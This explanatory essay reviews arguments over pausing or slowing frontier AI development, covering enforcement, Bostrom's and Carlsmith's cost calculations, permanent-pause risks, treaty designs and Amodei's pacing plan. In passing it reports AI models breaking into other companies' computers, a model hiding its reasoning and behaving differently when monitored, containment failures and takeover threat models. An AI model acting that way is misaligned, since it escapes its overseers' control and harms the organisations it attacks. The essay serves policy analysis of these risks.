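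Completely ruling out secret research would require a level of surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. Ending the pause would also be difficult. If an international body has to decide whether a new American model is safe, its staff will need to see how the model works. Some of them might be working for China and could pass the most advanced algorithms to a secret project there. Countries could avoid this by approving no new models, but then the pause would have no way to end. Carlsmith sees no easy solution, though he hopes that AI might one day evaluate models without revealing their secrets.

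Of the harms a pause could do, Carlsmith worries most that it would concentrate power. Countries might merge their AI work into one shared project to prevent cheating, or one country might use overwhelming military strength to hold the others back. Even a milder pause could move decisions from companies to governments, and especially to armed forces, which may or may not take safety more seriously. Unrestrained racing also concentrates power in the winner's hands, and he thinks a pause could give people time to build checks on that power. Rules that expire unless governments renew them would help, as would splitting oversight among several bodies. But he notes that while knowledge about alignment rarely gets lost during a pause, power can become more concentrated the longer the pause lasts.

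### Spending political will too early

Governments can't easily impose a costly pause twice. If they do it before most people can see the danger, and nothing bad happens, voters may decide the warnings were false and oppose a later pause when it is needed more. Carlsmith lists this kind of backlash among his concerns. The risk of backlash is also an argument for the "surgical" pause, which would come just before AI becomes dangerous, when extra time is most useful.

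Campaigning for a pause may do harm even if it fails. The blogger segyges, in *Against doom and pause AI*, thinks it adds noise and makes other measures harder to get, such as safety tests, release criteria and research into how models work internally. In *Quotes*, a collection on how safety work can backfire, Holden Karnofsky worries that safety goals offset each other, because making it less likely that AI takes over the world may make it more likely that the wrong people do.

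*You aren't in charge of the Overton window* replies that hardly anyone can forecast such effects. (The Overton window is the range of policies people consider respectable at a given time.) Allies, opponents and journalists may distort a proposal as they pass it on. Someone who softens their real view to save political will for later is relying on a prediction they have no good way to make.

Events since 2023 give the objection little support. The six months that the first letter asked for passed without a disaster, yet the 2025 statement attracted about four times as many signatures for a stricter demand, and people inside the companies have since asked for restraint too. Asking early doesn't seem to have reduced support for later requests. This doesn't settle what would happen after a real pause, which, unlike a letter, would cost people money and jobs.

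The objection is also hard to reconcile with Heninger's finding that governments tend to extend bans instead of lifting them. When the end date approaches, the coalition that won the ban still exists, and the industry that opposed it is poorer and weaker. If he is right, an early pause is more likely to outlast its purpose than to collapse before AI becomes dangerous. Critics can worry about either outcome, but they need to say which is more likely.

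### What the time is for

Supporters of a pause mostly want time for alignment research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks today's AI is "somewhat aligned" and that companies can cope with its odd failures by monitoring and correcting them. In his newsletter, *Import AI 461* (2026), he wrote that this won't be enough once AI does much of the work of building its successors, and that people need better alignment techniques before then.

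Hanson doubts that a pause would produce major advances in controlling AI, writing that "we have little reason to think we are close to dramatic gains." One of his readers replied that a pause could help even without brilliant insights, because haste makes companies careless. The reader guessed that foolish mistakes account for nearly half the risk of an unregulated race.

That figure is a guess, but OpenAI's decision to continue its July test despite warnings is consistent with it. The September pause gave the company enough time to repair its containment, but a pause of that length would be too short to learn how to align a superintelligence.

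A pause would also give researchers time to develop better tests. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Investigating models for misalignment* that most tests measure what a model can do, whereas alignment tests must determine whether it would misbehave. It calls alignment tests "still nascent", though it has already tried them on several Claude models, including one before its release. Inconclusive tests were one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause, and better ones would help governments decide when to start and end a pause.

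Finally, a pause might give governments time to set up regulators, train inspectors and agree on ways to check each other. They could do some of this without a pause, as the July letter asked, but laws and treaties take years, and developers can build a new model in months.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to use a pause to make some people much more intelligent, because they think people as clever as today's best scientists can't solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, wait for the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research. Copying a human brain into software might be quicker in the end, since copies could run fast and in large numbers. But fewer than 500 people work directly on that, and Carlsmith thinks success is still far off. A pause of a few years would be too short for either plan.

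Carlsmith assumes that other disasters, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, carry about a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove that risk. Another year of pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. Counting the ordinary deaths that a safe superintelligence might prevent raises this threshold to nearly one point. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and safety work halves it every three years, the first year of a pause lowers it by about two points, twenty times the risk from delay under the 0.1-point threshold. Waiting stops being worthwhile after about 13 years, or after about three years if the risk starts at 1%. If safety research makes no progress, even a month's pause isn't worthwhile, however high the risk from AI is.

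The halving time in that example is invented, but the calculation shows why Belrose's argument matters. If alignment research stalls without new models, the gain from waiting falls towards zero. The calculation also shows why Carlsmith criticises pause advocates who would wait for a formal proof of safety or near-total consensus. By then, further delay might add more risk than it removes. He prefers repeated checks, in which developers must meet a standard at each new level of capability, rather than one long pause that ends with the race resuming as before.

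### Which predictions can anyone check?

Both sides mostly make forecasts about a pause that has never happened. Experiments or records could test some of these forecasts before any pause begins.

| Prediction | How to check it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods from weaker models fail on stronger ones | Try them on the stronger model | Mixed: one worked on a model 4.5 times larger, another did nothing measurable for Claude Sonnet 4 |
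| Training removes hidden bad behaviour | Test whether models act differently when they know about monitoring | Against, in GPT-6 Astra |
| Capabilities jump when a pause ends | Only by ending one; other technologies are a rough guide | No good example in several hundred graphs |
| Careless researchers move to countries that haven't paused | Track where they work after one country restricts AI | None yet |
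| A secret project catches up within a few years | Measure how fast algorithms improve; the project itself stays hidden | Somewhere between one and four and a half years for 1–10% of the leader's chips |
| An early pause uses up political will | Compare public support before and after; nobody can see what would have happened otherwise | None for a real pause; support grew after the failed 2023 letter |
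| A year of pause lowers the risk of extinction | No known method | Expert judgment only |

The last row is the main claim for a pause and the hardest to check. The opposite claim, that a year of pause would raise the risk, is just as hard to check. Parts of both are still testable. If a company stopped training new models for six months and kept its alignment researchers working on the ones it had, it could record whether they kept getting results or stopped, as Belrose would predict. OpenAI's two pauses were too short to test this.

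## What would a pause cost, and could it become permanent?

Even a pause that made AI safer would delay its benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them and perhaps reverse ageing. If so, each year of waiting would mean about 62 million more deaths. The harm could be much greater if the pause never ended, or if governments needed oppressive powers to enforce it.

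### Bostrom's calculation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most detailed attempt to quantify what would be lost by delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die, rejecting the usual comparison with Russian roulette. He asks which launch date would give people alive today the most expected years of life.

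He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives more expected years when

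(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% therefore depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. Bostrom repeated the estimate in November on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where he said it was maybe "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that neither the paper nor the interview offers clinical evidence that anyone could live that long.

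Now or never is a poor description of the choice, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. It is worth waiting a little longer as long as

p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁

where p is the current risk of extinction from a launch, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). Roughly, waiting pays while the risk from AI falls faster than people die. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105, and the two sides are equal when p is 18.6%. The risk reaches that level after eight months, and Bostrom's model would then launch, with almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

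This table gives some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety research is fairly slow, because faster research soon makes a launch safe enough and very slow research leaves people little to gain by waiting.

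One of Bostrom's assumptions makes short waits look more harmful than they are. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he has 2.5% of people dying every year from the start. Only about 0.75% of the world's population actually dies each year, because most people die old. Putting 0.75% into the same formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years and the 6.8-month wait to 2.4 years. The 11 years is a little too long, since people alive now would be older by then and dying faster. Still, his finding that waits should be "modest" is much weaker with the real death rate.

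In the case with the eight-month wait, he finds that discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, he would launch at once. If people also dislike gambling with their lives, he would wait 1.1 years. A breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

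### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom would hurry to build a system capable enough to launch, then pause for months or a few years before launching it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest in the first months of that pause, because researchers could test the real system and use it to help them. In one of his cases, where the system would normally take five years to arrive, the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

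Bostrom's advice to hurry depends on this burst of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Researchers may also learn less from a system that hides its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did in some tests. And whoever reached that point first would have to stop just short of the prize. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leader uses up its lead, because it needs no new state powers and ends when a rival catches up. But he admits that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. If every developer hurries, none builds the lead it would need to slow down at the end.

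He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire and says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. The slogan does recommend speed for every stage before the last, and a company could easily quote only its first half.

### A break-even example

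A simpler example, with round numbers, shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end death at once, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay then costs the 0.75% of people who die during it, while extinction costs everyone. So the delay pays if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 10%, it has to fall to about 9.3%. (That is slightly less than 0.75 points, because some of the people who die during the year would have died anyway in a failed launch.)

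Other assumptions give other thresholds.

| Assumptions | How far a year's delay must cut the risk |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends death; only people now alive count | 0.75 points |
| The same, but ordinary medicine and existing AI halve the death rate during the pause | 0.4 points |
| Superintelligence adds only 20 years to an average of 40 | 0.25 points |
| Superintelligence ends death; ten future generations as large as today's also count | 0.07 points |
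| Future generations outweigh everything else, and other disasters carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year | 0.1 points |

In the third row, someone who dies during the delay loses 20 extra years, but the average person loses 60 years to extinction, so delay matters a third as much. In the fourth, extinction means losing eleven generations, while delay still means losing only 0.75% of one. The last row is Carlsmith's threshold from the argument about whether waiting helps.

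Even if new treatments took ten years to reach everybody, a year's delay would still move the whole schedule back by a year and lead to about one year's deaths. That number would be lower only if people could do some of the work during the pause. Hardin quotes Johnnie Moore, a signatory of the 2025 statement, who wants powerful AI tools that help cure diseases but no autonomous machines smarter than people. If such tools could deliver much of the medicine, delaying superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths.

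How long a pause is justified depends on the threshold. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 10% and halves every three years, the 0.1-point rule justified waiting about 13 years, while the 0.75-point rule would justify only about four and a half. If the risk starts at 1%, the first year of waiting cuts it by only 0.2 points. That is too little to justify waiting for the sake of people now alive, but enough if future generations dominate the calculation.

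People alive today also have different interests. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so by the same reasoning a year's delay is worthwhile for them if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.07 percentage points. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5% chance, and would need a cut of about 5 points. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, so a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should hurry more. This assumes that people care only about their own lives, but many 80-year-olds have grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people have parents and grandparents, so concern for family may roughly cancel out.

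### Do future people count?

Most critics in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that it leaves out future people. One compared this to advising someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others. Another noted that people want things that a count of healthy years misses, such as their children's happiness or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but thought it worth working out as one part of a more complicated ethics. He worked out the opposite view in 2003, when he calculated that if all possible future people count equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying technology for more than ten million years.

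Most people probably hold a view between these two. A critic of Bostrom pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and Bostrom replied that they spend far more on people who are already alive. The table's fourth row shows that even modest concern for later generations lowers the break-even point a lot. So anyone who argues against a pause by citing the deaths of people alive today has to defend giving almost no weight to people born later.

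Another commenter thought Bostrom had left out outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using obedient AI to rule everyone else forever. If a pause could make such outcomes less likely, including them would make an early launch less attractive. But Carlsmith fears that a pause might itself concentrate power.

### Could a pause become permanent?

These calculations assume that the pause ends. In 2023, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would instead impose restrictions with no predictable end, holding back advanced AI for more than ten years. He thought a law could ban development outright, a government could keep extending a temporary halt, or the rules could become so strict that nobody could satisfy them.

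Barnett used nuclear power to show how a pause could become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every reactor. In the United States, building nuclear plants remains legal, but capacity has barely grown since 1990, and he partly blames regulators. AI might be especially prone to this because nobody can prove that a model is safe. He thought that if the law demanded proof, companies might not be able to provide it for decades.

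History is mixed on whether pauses become permanent. Scientists and governments lifted the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 one on research that makes viruses more dangerous. But the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a 1963 treaty that still stands, and bans on human cloning have lasted too. The lifted moratoriums covered research that scientists badly wanted to resume and thought they could make safe. AI developers are at least as eager, and they have far more money at stake. But Heninger found that governments tend to extend bans instead of lifting them, which suggests that an AI pause could last.

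Bostrom suggests two ways a pause might last without anyone deciding that it should. The people in charge of a launch could keep postponing it, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps thinking "not yet". Or each generation of those in charge might be fairly young and healthy, and so have good reasons to wait a few decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this. The danger is greatest if one country dominates or an international body controls the timing.

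It is hard to argue that a pause is both unenforceable and likely to last forever. A worldwide pause with excellent enforcement would be the most likely to become permanent, but many opponents think such a pause is impossible. A poorly enforced pause would probably end when somebody cheated or withdrew. It might still do harm, but not by permanently keeping superintelligence from humanity.

wolajacy argues that even a brief pause could be permanent in effect. On this account, two forces drive AI: the falling cost of computing, which is slow and steady, and rising investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. Much of the recent exponential progress disappears once you control for investment. If a pause scared investors away, only the slow force would be left, and it would be hard to get the rest going again.

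A pause could well make investors panic, but funding for AI research recovered after collapsing in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. People would still use and pay for existing models during a pause, and anyone who restarted would have every algorithm discovered so far. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power developers need, so progress doesn't depend only on investment in chips. A decade's delay seems plausible, but a permanent halt seems much less so.

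Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a five-year pause would halve that. If we count only people now alive and assume superintelligence would end death, the pause is worthwhile unless it has more than about an 8% chance of never ending. Someone who thinks governments rarely lift bans could reasonably put the chance higher than that. Counting future generations changes the comparison, because a permanent pause, unlike extinction, leaves people alive who could change their minds. Preferring a moderate risk of extinction to a permanent pause, as wolajacy does, makes sense only if an ordinary human future is worth very little next to one with superintelligence.

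### Would a lasting pause need a police state?

Barnett also worries about what it would take to keep a pause going. Most countries would gain from ending tax havens, but they can't stamp them out, because any country that keeps its taxes low attracts so much money. He expects the reward for breaking a pause on AI to be much bigger. Cheating would also keep getting cheaper. He estimated that if a worldwide ban on better chips made computing power ten times more expensive, ordinary progress in hardware could cancel the increase in about a decade. To stop people improving the algorithms, governments would have to police what they now treat as free speech.

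Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. His example came from an earlier essay by Bostrom, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and officers watch for suspicious behaviour. Barnett also feared that the damage would outlast the pause. For comparison, East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification.

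In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group describe a less intrusive "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases with the model's weights built into the circuits. As the new chips came into use, governments would phase out the old ones. People would keep the benefits of existing AI, and inspectors would watch a few factories and suppliers rather than everybody. The researchers think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

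That condition could make the plan fail. They estimate that a cheat would now need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's best models. If a training run needs 200,000 chips today and efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the same run would need about 26 chips after five years, or about 800 at a threefold rate. Progress would probably slow during a pause, but if it didn't slow enough, governments would have to choose between ending the pause and watching people much more closely.

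The powers a government needs therefore depend on how long the pause lasts. A halt of a year or two needs inspectors in large data centres. One lasting decades, like the halt MIRI proposes, needs restrictions from the start on what people may research and publish, and governments would probably have to tighten them over time. Bostrom adds that a national pause that exempted the armed forces would move AI work into military hands, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. An international ban without exemptions might avoid that, but nobody could then resume the work anywhere.

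Barnett said he would prefer a police state to an AI catastrophe if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the argument for expecting one was abstract and had little to do with how real models behaved. That objection is weaker now that real models have broken into other companies' computers and hidden their reasoning in tests. But neither behavior shows that a catastrophe is imminent, so his condition isn't met.

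### How would a pause end?

An agreement with a clear ending would be much less likely to become permanent, and governments would have less reason to keep expanding their powers. But arms-control treaties offer little help in designing one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) examines agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and none of them specifies a test for when its purpose has been achieved. They mostly set a duration or provide a way for a dissatisfied country to leave.

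Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train AI and could raise the cap in steps. Finke grades seven ways to decide when to raise it, and ranks accuracy (whether the condition for raising the cap tracks the real danger) as the most important quality, followed by respect for national sovereignty, ease of checking and precedent.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Easy to check | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
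|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agreement has no built-in end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
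| A condition that the countries write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but nobody knows how to define it. The countries could ask a council of experts, but they might disagree with the council about which dangers matter. They could demand mathematical proof that a system is safe, though many developers consider that out of reach. Or they could hire people to attack the system and require that nobody succeed. Finke describes a test in which no attacker got harmful output on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people did so within five days.

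The other conditions also have problems. With a fixed date, companies can build up an overhang for the day the limit ends. If the limit ends after a period with few AI incidents, someone who wanted it to continue could cause incidents on purpose, and a quiet period under a limit is weak evidence of what would happen without one. A single global project would need extraordinary cooperation and might become more powerful than the countries that set it up.

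Finke recommends a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries couldn't agree on them by the end, they could extend the limit by two years or let it lapse. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the members could respond if an outsider started to catch up.

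Agreements lasted less than five years in every version of Gan's example, so this agreement might collapse before the organisation finished its work. Five years is also longer than Bostrom's model supports if the risk starts at 20%, at least with his death rate.

Whether a pause becomes permanent depends largely on what happens if the countries can't agree. If the limit stays in force until everyone consents to lift it, a single country can make it permanent by refusing. If it lapses without agreement, as under Finke's terms, a country that wants to race can reject every condition until the limit expires. Carlsmith wants supporters of restraint to accept that new evidence could make restraint the worse choice. The agreement could allow for that by requiring a vote every year or two on whether to extend the limit, which would pass with enough votes and which no single country could veto. It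 is unclear whether the United States or China would sign an agreement without a veto.

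## Could AI development be slowed instead of stopped?

Slowing AI development would avoid some of the difficulties of ending a pause, because companies would keep training models and no government would have to decide when they could start again. But someone would still have to set a speed limit, measure how fast development is going, and make every company comply.

Amodei published the best-known plan in September. He wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to align and safeguard each one and to let outsiders confirm that they had. The Hugging Face break-in did much to convince him that he needed a plan. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents, no better aligned than OpenAI's, could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

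### Amodei's three steps

Amodei would first put independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access that employees have. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that the evaluators could visit the offices, use internal systems, read internal risk assessments and publish what they found, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Checks that began just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet released the more capable of the models involved. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

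This step has gone furthest. Anthropic committed to it at once and OpenAI followed. In November Amodei wrote that evaluators had started work at Anthropic, and that the White House had recommended, in an accord on superintelligence, similar steps for the whole industry. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

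Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress. One kind of limit is a checkpoint, and the law firm Holland & Knight gives an example in *AI Pacing Agreements*: if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would need specific proof of alignment before continuing to train it or releasing it. The other kind restricts inputs, such as training compute, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei thinks companies could evade limits on inputs more easily than tests of how a model behaves.

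The last step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. It has four levels:

- a ban on especially dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons with AI
- compulsory safety assessments before anyone releases a model
- limits on how fast AI can improve itself
- wider restrictions on the pace of development, up to a full pause

Amodei thinks the first two are more achievable than a global slowdown, and he considers a worldwide pause unlikely. In the meantime, he wants to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. That means tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and better protection against smuggling, distillation and the theft of model weights.

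### How much delay would a limit buy?

In November, Amodei proposed a 60- to 90-day wait for each significantly more capable model, which would cap how fast AI can build better AI. If each model has to wait before it helps build the next, there can be at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule would have little effect if companies took a year over each generation, but a large one if AI cut that to a month. It doesn't limit how much better each new model may be, and a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count as significant.

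Anthropic is trying shorter delays in its own work. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company now waits 14 days before using a new model for research into more capable ones. It also delayed the start of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

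Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much delay such measures would cause. The last row of the table gives the schedule from the project's own plan, described below, rather than an estimate.

| Limit | Delay |
|---|---|
| One large training run starts six weeks late while research continues | 2 to 3 days before AI gains dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research; 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
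| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months before AI can do all AI research; 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| At most 15% of a company's compute goes to making AI more capable | 1 year before AI research speeds up explosively |
| Verified slowdown by the United States and China | 10 years before superintelligence |

These are medians with very wide ranges. The figures for the 60- to 90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous. He also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the late training run. But the differences between the rows are so large that the ranking is probably right. Anthropic's six-week delay, though longer, achieves much less than the 14-day wait would if the company kept it up, because researchers can keep improving the algorithms while the training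 run is on hold.

### How would anyone measure the pace?

Training compute is the easiest thing to measure, but it tracks progress poorly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. A law that covered only training runs above a fixed size would exempt stronger models every year.

A regulator could instead count all the compute a company uses for research, whatever the size of its largest training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide up their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then have to shift some of their compute away from work on more capable models. Larsen and Dean give the example below for an imaginary company.

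| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on the share of compute to cause a delay of about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. Such a cap becomes less restrictive as the stock of chips grows. If a company's total compute doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumed in his model of two countries, 15% of it would equal 64% of today's total after a little over a year.

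The auditor would also have to decide which research makes AI more capable, which is sometimes unclear. For example, training models on people's ratings advanced alignment, but it also made the models into products that millions of people wanted.

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three measures that Anthropic has published about itself. Since August, Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and has taken some part in more than 90% of it. Monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions made by its research and engineering agents, or more than 20,000 in total. In one week in July, safety work received 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute. These figures would be useful for comparing one year with the next, or one company with another if others published them too. However,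 Anthropic chose the definitions, and the compute figure comes from a single week, which is a small sample.

According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated from inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought the acceleration was probably mostly due to AI doing AI research. It shows up clearly only if you include models that Anthropic has not released, so anyone who relies on public models would underestimate it. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down.

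If a law required Anthropic to return to its earlier speed, METR's central estimate implies the company would have to halve its pace, though the cut could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds.

### A slowdown run by two governments

In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five colleagues. *AI 2040* proposes a far more ambitious plan, called Plan A. In its scenario, American and Chinese leaders agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, just before AI would have taken over AI research completely.

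Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. Monitoring equipment for those data centres doesn't exist yet but might be ready in one or two years. All AI research would become public, which would let each side see what the other was doing and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

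Companies could then train better models, but only up to a ceiling that both governments raised at the same time. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people. They would keep those AIs in sealed data centres, where other countries' AIs would monitor them, and set them to work on alignment. Around 2040, if people were confident that alignment was solved, they would hand some powers over to aligned AI and later allow superintelligence.

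The plan deliberately slows AI development less than it could. The AI Futures Project expects the agreement to break down if it drags on, as arms-control treaties have. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired this year, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A longer slowdown would also give anyone hiding chips more time to use them. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret effort with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

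That decade may be optimistic. By the simple formula for a secret project's progress, a project with 1.5% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in 2.3 to 4 years, depending on how fast algorithms improve. The comparison is a little unfair, because the formula assumes a secret team improves its algorithms as fast as the whole industry does, and because the secret project in Plan A would have to do more than catch up. But the 98.5% also looks high, since Koopmanschap and Barten thought a million chips, about 5% of the total, might stay unaccounted for.

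Amodei and Kokotajlo's group disagree most sharply about the American lead. Amodei wants to enlarge it so that democracies have time to be careful, while Kokotajlo's group would give it up. They think China would sign a deal because it is losing, and an enforced tie is better than a defeat. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the state that is behind has the strongest reason to keep racing, so an offer that lets China catch up at least addresses the right obstacle. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, points out that the trailing state in that model stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that taking away its chips doesn't have that effect. But no American government has shown any interest in a tie.

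Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put humanity first. Plan A's creators admit they assume that the American government makes good decisions, and they call the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. They think most AI policies would look worse if someone explained in the same detail how they were supposed to succeed. This is a fair challenge to Amodei, because the third step of his plan is one of its least developed parts.

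### Does a slowdown need the same agreement as a pause?

A slowdown agreed between countries would face most of the same problems as a pause. A government that would cheat on a pause because it feared losing the AI race would cheat on a slowdown for the same reason, and inspectors would still have to find hidden chips.

A slowdown is in one respect harder to check than a stop, because inspectors have to tell permitted progress from progress that is too fast. Amodei's model for a limit on self-improvement is the arms-control agreements of the 1970s, but The New Indian Express notes that those limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 treaty on nuclear tests allowed underground tests because neither side could reliably detect the other's. Similarly,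 governments could start with the first two levels of Amodei's list and postpone the speed limit until someone can measure how fast AI is progressing.

Supporters of pacing reply that the United States can slow down a little by itself, because Chinese companies learn from American ones and would slow down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with domestic limits and later expanding them into an international agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American progress to follow. It concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

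If those figures are right, the United States could adopt a 60- to 90-day waiting period without a treaty and still stay ahead. The year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain would use up most of the lead, and a ten-year slowdown would not be feasible. So the United States could slow down without China's agreement only if the slowdown were short. The figures are also untested estimates, because American companies have never slowed down for long enough to show how Chinese companies would respond.

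Delaying model releases would harm the US lead over China less than slowing development would, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk doesn't count such a delay as pacing, because companies would keep improving their models in private.

### Is a delay enough?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objects that pacing only delays superintelligence. Everyone who proposes pacing accepts this, so the dispute is about what people can do with the extra time.

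Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to improve operations (monitoring, isolation of models under test, control of training data), alignment, methods for seeing what goes on inside models, and tests. Better operations would probably have prevented the summer's break-ins, and companies can make those improvements in months. Lifland wants many years, because he doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research.

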